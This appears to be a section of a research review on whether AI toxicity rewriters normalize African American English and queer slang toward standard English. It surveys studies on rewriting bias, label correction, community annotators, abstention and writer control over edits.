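In-group queer speech fits the claim less well because it is not a complete variety in the way AAE is. Much of what distinguishes it is vocabulary, and people who share the slang may otherwise speak quite different kinds of English. But the charge requires only that the words have settled meanings among their users, as "cunty" does when used as praise.

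Flores and Rosa also dispute that Standard English is a definite set of forms. They treat it as a cultural emblem that people believe in even though nobody can say exactly what it consists of. Linguists such as Rosina Lippi-Green call the belief in a single correct form of a language "standard language ideology". If Flores and Rosa are right, a developer can't defend a rewriter by saying it merely makes text neutral, because what sounds neutral depends on who is listening and who they think is speaking.

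This view makes normalization harder to measure, since a researcher has to decide which forms count as standard. Counting particular features makes the problem manageable. For example, adding "is" to "she at work" removes a known feature of AAE, whether or not anyone can define Standard English as a whole.

### Evidence from general rewriting

Published outputs show that rewriters can move AAE towards Standard American English (SAE), but they do not show how often this happens. Two studies of large language models (LLMs) as writing assistants give a better idea of how models change whole texts, although those models were polishing ordinary writing rather than removing offensive language.

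Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. They then measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text. When the models were told to rephrase the Reddit stories, variance fell by 31% with GPT-3.5 and by 51% with Llama 3. Variance fell by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 main comparisons.

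The rewrites kept the meaning, at least by an embedding measure similar to those used to score rewriters, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95. Such scores would therefore barely reflect the loss of variety.

The researchers also tested whether classifiers could still guess the original writers' traits from the rewrites. They trained the classifiers on the original texts, then ran them on the rewrites. The table shows the F1 scores for four traits. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing that was lost after rewriting.

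| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

These losses are larger than the small drops in F1 suggest, but they may overstate how much information disappeared, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts. A classifier trained on rewrites might detect information that is still present in a different form.

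The classifiers also more often mistook the rewritten texts for the work of older, male and Democratic authors. A shift towards older men roughly fits the claim that rewriting normalizes marginalized speech, but a shift towards Democrats is harder to interpret. The gender and party results appear to come from 710 congressional texts, whose authors are not typical of the people whose posts a platform might rewrite. The tests did not cover race or dialect.

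In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) looked for traces of authors' native languages in computational linguistics abstracts. They trained classifiers to sort abstracts into eight groups, including American and British English, and then had LLMs rewrite the abstracts. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by 0.15 to 0.35 for most combinations of model and period. After GPT-4o rewrote abstracts from 2015 or earlier, one classifier correctly labeled 11% of the British ones, down from 56%.

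Utami and Sasano interpret this as a move towards American English. Their figures imply that the classifier labelled about 58 of the 400 older abstracts American before rewriting and about 114 afterwards. But they also imply that the number labelled Korean rose from about 47 to about 86, and polishing an abstract presumably doesn't make its English more Korean. The unfamiliar style may have confused the classifier. The study is better evidence that rewriting hides a writer's background than that it moves text towards a particular variety of English.

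LLMs did not start this trend. In the original abstracts, before any rewriting for the experiment, F1 fell most between the period up to 2015 and the years 2016 to 2022, when neural machine translation was spreading. The further fall after 2022 was not statistically significant. Utami and Sasano call their rewriting results an upper bound, because authors don't all run their whole abstract through the same model.

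Rewriting also removes distinguishing features from British English, a high-status variety, so the loss doesn't affect only marginalized people. To show that rewriting marginalizes a group, a critic needs evidence that it changes that group's language more than other people's, or that the same amount of change harms the group more. Neither study compared groups in this way.

Both studies are most relevant to LLMs given broad instructions and much less so to a rewriter such as MaRCo, which mostly copies its input. It is therefore plausible but unproven that prompted LLMs systematically normalize marginalized speech, and there is little evidence that systems that edit lightly do so.

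### Whether removing an insult requires standard English

In "that moron be late every day", the insult ("moron") and the dialect feature ("be") are separate words, so a rewriter can remove the insult and keep the dialect. Removing the offence therefore does not require making ordinary AAE grammar more like SAE.

Removing toxicity sometimes requires changing dialect or in-group language. Under a word-based definition of toxicity, a rewriter has to remove a reclaimed slur, even if a group of friends normally use it with each other. Dialect can also be part of an insult when somebody imitates it to ridicule its speakers. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, cite research on non-Black social media users who mimic or mock AAE. A rewriter that keeps the imitation in such a post also keeps some of the mockery.

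LLMs may be able to write AAE well enough to preserve it. Sandoval and colleagues asked three models to continue interviews and tweets in AAE, and had 228 Black Americans rate continuations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The participants used a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) to rate whether an interview continuation sounded like something a Black American would say. The real speakers averaged 0.39 and GPT-4o mini averaged 1.01.

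The formal rewrites that GPT-4o mini wrote for ParaDeHate therefore don't show that it couldn't produce convincing AAE. In this experiment, though, the researchers gave each model two to five examples of real AAE, because without them the models had ignored the instruction, refused, or lost track of the conversation.

The models also tended to exaggerate AAE. Annotators saw far more AAE features in GPT-4o mini's interview continuations than in the real ones, with averages of 1.18 and 0.18. When Llama 3 continued tweets, annotators slightly agreed on average that the text sounded like someone making fun of Black speakers. Rewriting is easier than continuing text, because the model can copy the writer's own grammar.

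### What Black users want

Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when an AI system should use AAE. The scenarios included a customer service bot, an educational avatar, and autocomplete for emails and text messages. For each, respondents could choose mainstream English, AAE, automatic matching of the user's variety, a setting that lets the user switch, or no preference.

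Most respondents wanted either mainstream English or a setting they could control. They preferred mainstream English for email but were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The sample came from an online research panel and leaned towards people with some college education, so preferences may differ among other Black Americans.

Many people shift register deliberately, which is a serious objection to the claim that speakers don't choose the dominant register. Flores and Rosa mention research on Barack Obama's strategic blending of mainstream and African American ways of speaking. A Black employee who asks for help with an email to a client may want every trace of African American English removed, and a rewriter that kept it would go against that choice.

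Unlike autocomplete, which suggests words the user hasn't written yet, a rewriter replaces words the user has already chosen. Someone who types "he be late" to a friend has decided which variety to use, and the survey did not cover whether a system should overrule that decision. Its results are consistent with a rule that the rewriter should keep the writer's variety, whether AAE or mainstream English.

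*Finding A Voice* (2025) reports that text chatbots using AAE did no better than those using SAE, even with AAE speakers. This is limited evidence that dialect matters less in rewriting than critics suppose, because participants judged conversations as observers and the study was about how a chatbot should talk. People can dislike a machine's imitation of AAE and still object when a machine corrects their own speech.

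One participant in *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found it "almost disrespectful" when ChatGPT continued her story in AAE, and compared its slang to films from the 1970s. She still thought that AI needs to understand what AAE speakers are saying.

Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use writing tools. Each participant spent three minutes writing gossip in Google Docs as if texting a best friend, and afterward discussed its suggested corrections. An interviewer then asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

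Participants often complained about losing control of their own words. One said that autocorrect changed her slang until her messages made no sense. Another had to undo its changes, and a third said that the paraphrasing tool Quillbot "just completely changes" wording he had already got right. Many participants also valued these tools for helping them sound more professional, so the same person can want standardization in a job application and resent it in a message to a friend.

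A preference for mainstream English in formal settings may partly reflect pressure. Sandoval and colleagues point out that Black Americans face discrimination at work and at school because of how they speak and write. An employee who expects to lose a promotion for using AAE has a strong reason to avoid it, whatever she would prefer in a fairer workplace.

Flores and Rosa criticize the usual way of reconciling these pressures, which they call "appropriateness". On this view, every variety is legitimate but only some are appropriate in schools and offices. They argue that this leaves the racial hierarchy in place and asks marginalized speakers to adapt to it. But they explicitly set aside whether an individual should use standard forms to get by, so their argument gives a rewriter no reason to refuse a writer who asks for formal English. It is a stronger objection to a developer who decides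 for all of a platform's users that AAE is inappropriate there.

### Whether normalization harms the writer

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) ask researchers who call a system biased to explain what harm it does, to whom and why. They also ask researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), which draws on their work, defines representational harm as language that restricts a person's identity by exaggerating or oversimplifying. It distinguishes this from allocative harm, which denies a person a resource or an opportunity.

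A rewriter could cause both representational and allocative harm. Suppose a tenant posts on a city's complaints page, "My idiot landlord be cutting the heat off", and the rewriter returns "My landlord is cutting the heat off." The tenant may conclude that the city regards her ordinary grammar as part of the offence, which would be a representational harm. The rewrite also turns a repeated problem, marked by "be cutting", into a single event. If a housing officer then treats the case as less urgent, she suffers an allocative harm too.

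Xu and colleagues argue that making AAE speakers switch to White-aligned English is a microaggression that can cause psychological harm. They add that a model suited only to White-aligned English reinforces the stigma that AAE is "bad" English. These predictions are reasonable, but their experiments did not measure how people felt.

Basoah and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their participants described corrections as hurtful and alienating, and some feared that these tools would further marginalize their culture. One participant said autocorrect doesn't recognize the slang word "fleek" because "it wasn't built for us".

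The study shows that some users feel harmed, but not how many or how badly. The researchers recruited participants through the lead researcher's social media, group chats and university channels, and every participant already used writing tools. None of the tools was a toxicity rewriter. One might be more hurtful than autocorrect because it implies that the message was offensive, not just misspelled, but this is untested.

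Normalization could also benefit the writer. Flores and Rosa discuss the educator Lisa Delpit, who argues that schools should affirm AAE while explicitly teaching its speakers the "codes of power", the ways of talking and writing that powerful institutions expect. By her reasoning, a tool that helps someone write in the expected style could give them access to jobs and influence. Sandoval and colleagues cite research in which LLMs showed prejudice against AAE when judging employability, so standard grammar might protect a writer from biased software as well as biased employers.

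Flores and Rosa reply that adopting standard forms often doesn't work, because listeners judge the speaker's race as well as the words. They discuss Estela, a Mexican American doctoral student whose professors called her Spanish limited but could say little about what was wrong with it. In another of their examples, a teacher at a mostly African American high school heard "he was" and "she was" as mistakes and wanted her students to stop saying them, although both are standard.

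These cases show that standard language doesn't guarantee fair treatment, but the listeners in them knew who was speaking. Most of Estela's professors agreed that her written work was competent. A stranger reading an anonymous post has only the text to judge by, so standard grammar may protect an online writer better than it protected Estela. That protection would probably be weaker where a profile shows the writer's race.

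Preserving dialect wouldn't solve the underlying problem either. In a later essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Rosa and Flores argue that affirming linguistic diversity must come with demands for wider social change. A rewriter that left every AAE feature intact would stop adding to the stigma, but some readers would still look down on AAE.

### Deletion and the people whom abuse hurts

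Supporters of rewriting can point out that the usual alternative is to delete the message. If an AAE speaker writes "that moron be late every day and the boss don't care", deletion removes the complaint as well as the insult. Even a rewrite in SAE would keep the complaint, so when a platform would otherwise remove a message, a normalizing rewrite usually silences the writer less than deletion does.

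Rewriting compares less favourably with deletion when the message was harmless. A rewriter should leave "he be late every day" alone, and changing it is a mistake, though a smaller one than deleting it. Because a rewrite seems milder than a deletion, a platform may also lower the toxicity score at which it acts. Suppose it used to delete 50 harmless AAE posts a day and now rewrites 180. Each mistake does less harm than before, but there are more than three times as many.

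Deleting a post has one advantage over rewriting it. A rewritten post stays online under the writer's name, so if the rewriter has misread the AAE, readers will attribute the mistake to the writer.

Another objection is that Black and queer people are often the targets of abuse, so a platform that protected every insult as self-expression would fail many of the people it meant to respect. This is a good reason to remove insults, but not to standardize grammar. Protecting people from abuse conflicts with respecting their speech only when some members of a group have reclaimed a word that still hurts others.

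### Suggestions, defaults and forced rewrites

How much rewriting normalizes marginalized speech depends on who has the final say over the text. With a suggestion, the platform shows a rewrite but posts the original unless the writer accepts the change. With a default, it posts the rewrite unless the writer objects. With a forced rewrite, the writer can't post the original.

A suggestion leaves the choice with the writer, so the full charge of normalizing marginalized speech does not hold in most cases. Someone who accepts a more formal version of an email is using the tool as intended. Suggestions can still hurt, because a person who sees the same correction every day may take it as a judgement on how they speak. A suggestion also stops being optional if the platform hides or downgrades the post when the writer declines it.

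Autocorrect, for example, changes text by default, and the people Basoah and colleagues interviewed described its drawbacks. The writer has to notice and undo each change. If the system changes AAE more often, that work falls mostly on AAE speakers. If it changed 40% of harmless messages in AAE and 22% of equivalent messages in SAE, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day would have to restore 20 when writing in AAE and 11 when writing in SAE. Anyone in a hurry will let some changes stand, which is poor evidence that they agreed to them.

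The charge is strongest when the rewrite is forced. A platform can defend making writers remove an insult as it would any other rule against abuse. That defence doesn't cover changes to harmless grammar or slang, and a writer who rejects those changes can only say nothing. If the rewriter normalizes AAE, a forced rewrite meets every condition of the charge except possibly harm, which will vary by writer.

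Some proposed uses don't fit these categories because somebody other than the writer controls the rewriting. Protasov and colleagues suggest that a streaming service could rewrite abusive words as a video plays, so that children can watch. A parent would make that choice, and everyone else could still watch the original, so the speaker loses less than under a forced rewrite. But if the system also standardized a character's AAE, the character would speak in a way that neither the writer nor the actor intended. Protasov and colleagues also propose checking a customer service chatbot's replies for abusive words. This doesn't rewrite any person's speech, and the main question is which varieties of English the customers want the chatbot to use.

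## Ways to reduce over-editing

A remedy for over-editing is useful only if it reduces needless changes without leaving more real abuse in place. Few published tests measure both effects, and the tests of better labels evaluate classifiers rather than rewriters.

### Correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* tested whether general methods for removing bias from text classifiers also work for toxicity detection. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 86,000 tweets from the Founta collection, about 32,000 of them labelled toxic.

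One method trains the classifier together with a simple model that sees only the estimated dialect of each tweet. The simple model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, which pushes the classifier to rely on other evidence, and the researchers discard the simple model after training. Another method trains the classifier on a third of the tweets and leaves out those that are easy to classify, since a superficial clue may be all that makes them easy. The most successful version kept the tweets on which the classifier had been least confident of the correct label.

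Neither method reduced the bias by much, so the researchers tried changing the labels. They gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it turn AAE tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. The table shows the results, including those from a separate test on 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race.

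| Training data or method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | F1 for toxic tweets | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 92.3 | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| With dialect-only model | 16.1% | 92.3 | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 92.6 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 91.6 | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

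Relabelling worked best, but most false positives remained. The classifier would send about 127 of every 1,000 harmless African American English (AAE) tweets to a rewriter, instead of 168. Training on the hardest tweets also lowered the false positive rate, but it reduced flags on white authors' tweets proportionally more, so the racial disparity grew.

F1 fell by less than a point with relabelling, which suggests the classifier still caught most abuse. The researchers warn that this score isn't fully reliable, because the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. They also don't report how much abuse written in AAE the new classifier missed. When they checked 50 of the changed labels themselves, they agreed with 84% on average. If that rate holds for all 954 relabelled tweets, they would still call about 150 of them toxic.

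Relabelling is also open to an objection of principle, because it accepts an AAE tweet only if the standard English version passes, so White-aligned English remains the measure of what is acceptable. In the method's defence, the classifier still trains on the original AAE wording, and nobody's message changes. The practical risk is that the translation removes an insult. In one published example, GPT-3 replaced the n-word with "guy", and the tweet was then labelled harmless. That may have been right if the use was friendly, but the same replacement would make a hostile use look harmless. The researchers caution against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE. They recommend human translations and AAE-speaking annotators instead.

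In the same study, one version of the combined training that targeted swear words cut false positives on tweets with general profanity from 64.7% to 43.7%, but F1 on the whole test set fell from 92.3 to 85.6. Some of that drop may reflect friendly swearing that annotators had wrongly marked as toxic, though the classifier probably also missed more abuse.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) summarizes work by other researchers who fine-tuned a toxicity classifier on AAE. A brief search found no later method tested on both the dialect gap and the amount of abuse missed. Resende and colleagues tested existing tools in 2024 and found that most were still biased against AAE expressions. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect is an easier way to change labels, but it may make them reluctant to mark real abuse.

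### Annotators from the affected communities

Goyal and colleagues tested whether raters from a group judge comments about that group differently. They recruited African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither, all in the United States. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments.

The differences were small and went in both directions. African American raters were about as likely as the control group to call a comment toxic. Their odds of marking a comment as a threat were 1.4 times as high, while their odds of marking one as an insult were about 6% lower. LGBTQ raters were slightly more likely than the control group to mark every kind of toxicity. Recruiting raters from these communities therefore doesn't simply reduce the number of flags, but it could still improve a classifier if these raters recognise harmless comments and threats that other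 people misread.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found larger disagreements. Their 828 annotators rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Each post had three ratings from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, mostly because outsiders saw harm where members did not. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

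The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different labels and tested them against the judgements of group members:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Both, by majority | 74.9% |
| Group members | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on this kind of data, regardless of who labeled it. Using members' labels instead of outsiders' raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or about 19 of the 669 test posts. The advantage over mixed labels was only about two posts. The test also favored members' labels, because they defined the correct answers. Accuracy counts both false alarms and missed abuse as errors, so it doesn't show which fell.

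Both studies used text about these groups, not messages that members had written to one another. The posts in *ModelCitizens* came from a collection of machine-generated text, and some were placed in invented conversations. The results therefore can't show whether such training would protect habitual "be" or a reclaimed slur. Members also disagree with one another, as the low agreement about reclaimed slurs showed. Labeling also exposes them to abuse aimed at people like them. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by drawing only 30% of the comments from those that Perspective had scored above 0.6.

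Rewriters might improve more if fluent AAE speakers wrote the parallel pairs, with instructions to remove the insult and keep the grammar. The speakers should also be able to mark a sentence as harmless without risking their pay, which the ParaDetox rules did not allow. Nobody appears to have trained a rewriter on pairs collected this way.

### Smaller edits and harmless messages

A rewriter can change only the words identified as offensive and copy the rest. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) concludes that local edits are usually enough, based on a language model's classification of the edits in human rewrites in nine languages. In English, 60% of the edits rephrased a toxic passage, 27% deleted it and 13% inserted something new. Insertions made up no more than 14% in any language. The classification covered only how editors handled toxic passages,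 so it does not show whether they also corrected harmless grammar.

Smaller edits can leave abuse in place. On HateXplain inputs, Park's span-guided rewrites lowered Perspective's toxicity score by an average of 0.42, compared with 0.53 for unguided rewrites. The guided rewrites also had the advantage of using offensive words marked by people. A deployed rewriter would have to find those words itself, and a biased detector might mark "be" or "Muslim". Limiting edits to the marked words would then protect the rest of the text but still let the rewriter change those terms.

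The rewriter also needs to be able to return a message unchanged. *LaSEr-Edit* (2024), a system for editing text that language models generate, prompts a model to list the smallest toxic passages, or to return an empty list if there are none. A rewriter could use the same instruction and edit nothing when the list is empty.

Chinese data suggests that abstaining would often be appropriate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the ToxiRewriteCN collection in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*. They used existing toxicity labels, a language model and manual checks to select 5,132 texts for rewriting. When annotators reviewed the drafts, they marked 709 of the originals, or 14%, as non-toxic and discarded another 2,856, or 56%, as too toxic to rewrite. A rewriter that could not abstain would have edited both groups.

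Sometimes the rewriter lacks the information to improve a message. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) had GPT-3.5 revise 35 toxic sentences from reviews of scientific papers and judged 28 of the revisions favourably. But for unconstructive criticism, it recommends reminding the reviewer to give better feedback, because a model can hardly add useful detail about a paper it hasn't read.

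The right cut-off for abstaining depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a message is abusive, *a* the harm of a needless rewrite and *b* the harm of leaving abuse in place. If a rewrite removes the abuse completely, rewriting does less expected harm than abstaining when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If leaving abuse unchanged is four times as harmful as a needless rewrite, the system should rewrite any sentence whose probability of being abusive is above 0.2. Suppose a biased classifier gives the harmless sentence "he be late every day" a probability of 0.3 and "he is late every day" 0.1. The system then rewrites only the African American English version. Raising the cut-off to 0.4 would leave both sentences unchanged, but it would also leave any real abuse that scores between 0.2 and 0.4, so abstaining from more rewrites doesn't replace better labels.

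Developers could also train a rewriter to leave harmless messages unchanged by adding such messages to its training data, each paired with an identical copy. The sentences that ParaDetox workers set aside as inoffensive would be suitable, especially if combined with harmless messages in AAE. Developers could then measure the over-edit rate on new harmless messages to see whether the training worked, and test the rewriter on abusive messages to see whether it had become too reluctant to edit. The available studies report neither result for AAE.

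### Keeping anger without the insult

Wang and colleagues built ToxiRewriteCN because language models tend to make rewrites too polite. In their opening example, a customer complains angrily about a slow delivery. A polite rewrite hides the anger, and the customer service agent misunderstands the complaint. The collection has 1,556 toxic texts, each with its toxic words marked and a rewrite that still expresses the writer's feelings.

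The researchers tested 17 models and used a classifier to label each rewrite as still toxic, polite, or neutral. Neutral here means that the rewrite removed the abuse but kept the emotion. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Still toxic | Neutral | Polite | Marked toxic words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 62.0% | 7.5% | 98.3% |
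| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 58.6% | 5.0% | 91.8% |
| o1 | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 57.8% | 21.3% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% | 83.4% |

The share of polite rewrites ranged from 4.8% to 21.5% across models. o1 had the lowest share but left nearly two in five texts toxic, so avoiding politeness can mean leaving abuse in place. This trade-off varies by model, however. Llama 3 8B did badly on both measures, while GPT-4o had the highest share of neutral rewrites.

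Gemini 2.5 Pro removed 98.3% of the marked words, yet the classifier still labeled 30.6% of its rewrites toxic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to flag emotionally intense rewrites, so some of these may have been angry but not abusive. If so, developers who select models by the classifier's scores will bring back the politeness they wanted to avoid. Alternatively, the models may have removed the swear words and left veiled insults. People would have to read the flagged rewrites to find out which happened more often.

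In a separate comparison of 100 pairs, annotators preferred the neutral rewrite in 79 cases and the polite one in 21. They were asked which version better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity, a criterion that favoured rewrites that kept the emotion. Park's judges, by contrast, mostly preferred the prompt that asked for a respectful sentence.

ToxiRewriteCN excludes hate speech and identity attacks, and it wasn't designed to test dialect. Its approach could help keep a rewriter from making an AAE writer's blunt complaint sound like a formal letter, but it wouldn't stop the rewriter from changing "he be late" to an equally angry "he is late".

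### Asking for a particular variety

Developers can also specify in the prompt which language variety they want. *AraDetox* prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 10,500 harmful posts in natural social media language in four varieties of Arabic: Modern Standard Arabic (the formal variety used across the Arab world), Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian. The models produced eight rewrites of each post, 84,000 in total.

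Naming a variety did not keep the edits small. The systems made 94 to 123 word edits per 100 words of the original, compared with 47 in 400 Arabic rewrites from an earlier human-annotated collection. The count includes insertions as well as replacements and deletions, so it can exceed 100. Similarity scores were still high, at about 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.957 for the earlier set. A system can therefore replace most of a writer's wording and still score high on similarity.

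The results on tone are more encouraging. Sentiment classifiers labelled 72% to 75% of the original posts negative. That share fell by 15 to 23 percentage points in the standard Arabic rewrites, but by only 2 to 7 points in the dialect ones. Three native speakers checked 2,400 rewrites and found that the dialect versions removed the offence about as often as the standard ones. With GPT-5, for example, the rates were all between 87% and 88%. Asking for a dialect may therefore preserve more of the writer's anger without leaving more abuse, although the classifiers may also score dialect and standard Arabic differently.

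GPT-5 introduced new content in about 24% to 25% of its dialect versions, compared with 13% of its standard Arabic versions. Gemini did so in 14% to 18% of its dialect versions and 12% of its standard Arabic versions.

The models had to remove the offence and adapt the post to the requested dialect at the same time, so the edit counts don't show which changes each task required. The paper treats the Modern Standard Arabic rewrites as staying mostly within the original variety, but its sources include collections of Tunisian, Levantine and Saudi posts. Turning a Tunisian post into Modern Standard Arabic is itself normalization, and the prompt offered no Tunisian version.

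It is also unclear how authentic the dialects are. One native speaker checked the dialect during quality control, but the human evaluators did not rate it. The paper instead compared the rewrites' vocabulary with collections of real dialect text, and GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine rewrites were closest to the Egyptian collection.

For AAE, the equivalent would be a prompt that asks for AAE, but this could make a model exaggerate the dialect or add it to messages that had none. Asking the model to keep the writer's own grammar avoids guessing the dialect and is closer to what the writer wants preserved. Activation steering towards AAE would carry the same risks as prompting for it.

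### Letting the writer refuse the edit

Even a good rewriting system will misinterpret some messages, and the writer is usually the person most likely to notice the mistake. An interface can show the original beside the rewrite, highlight each change, and post nothing until the writer chooses a version.

*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) tested a related tool, which helps people write replies to online hate. The ten participants linked their sense of control to contributing their own ideas, choosing among suggestions and editing the text. Some found the suggestions generic or too empathetic to sound like them. Writing also took longer with the tool. Other people rated the assisted replies higher on average, but these raters agreed little with one another, and the tool may not have caused the improvement because the tasks were done in a fixed order.

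A button for refusing edits is not enough if people seldom use it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI readily accepted suggestions that roughly matched their views or didn't contradict them. One participant accepted a suggestion while admitting, "I may not have framed it in the same way". Accepting was the easiest option in that interface. Keeping the original in the message box and making each edit a separate choice should make people less likely to accept changes without thinking, but it would also mean more work for the writer.

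*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) studied people writing comments on threads about homophobia and Islamophobia with help from a language model, and compared the toxicity, sentiment and wording of their first drafts with the final versions. Researchers could use the same comparison to count how many AAE features or identity terms writers lose after using a rewriter, and how many they restore. A brief search found no user study of a toxicity rewriter with AAE speakers or queer writers.

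At least one large platform has chosen automatic rewriting instead. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, announced in March 2026 that it would rephrase banned language in chat, according to ARY News' *Roblox launches AI chat filter to rephrase offensive language* (2026). "Hurry tf up!" becomes "Hurry up!", where the old filter would have shown a row of hash signs. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox launches AI-powered chat system that automatically rephrases inappropriate messages* says the system focused mainly on profanity at launch. Neither report mentions whether writers can decline the new wording.

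Roblox notifies everyone in the chat when it rephrases a message. Readers then know that the new wording isn't the writer's own, but they also see that the writer was flagged for breaking a rule. If the filter flags a harmless message in AAE, the writer is misquoted and embarrassed in front of the other players. A private preview would let the writer catch the mistake before anyone else sees it, though it would slow down a fast game.

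Giving writers complete control would let an abuser refuse every edit. A platform could require writers to remove insults and make all other changes optional. Writers would also need a way to challenge a required edit, since the system might have misread a reclaimed slur or a quotation as an insult. The studies of writing tools described here don't measure how much abuse this design would let through, or how often writers would use it to protect their dialect.
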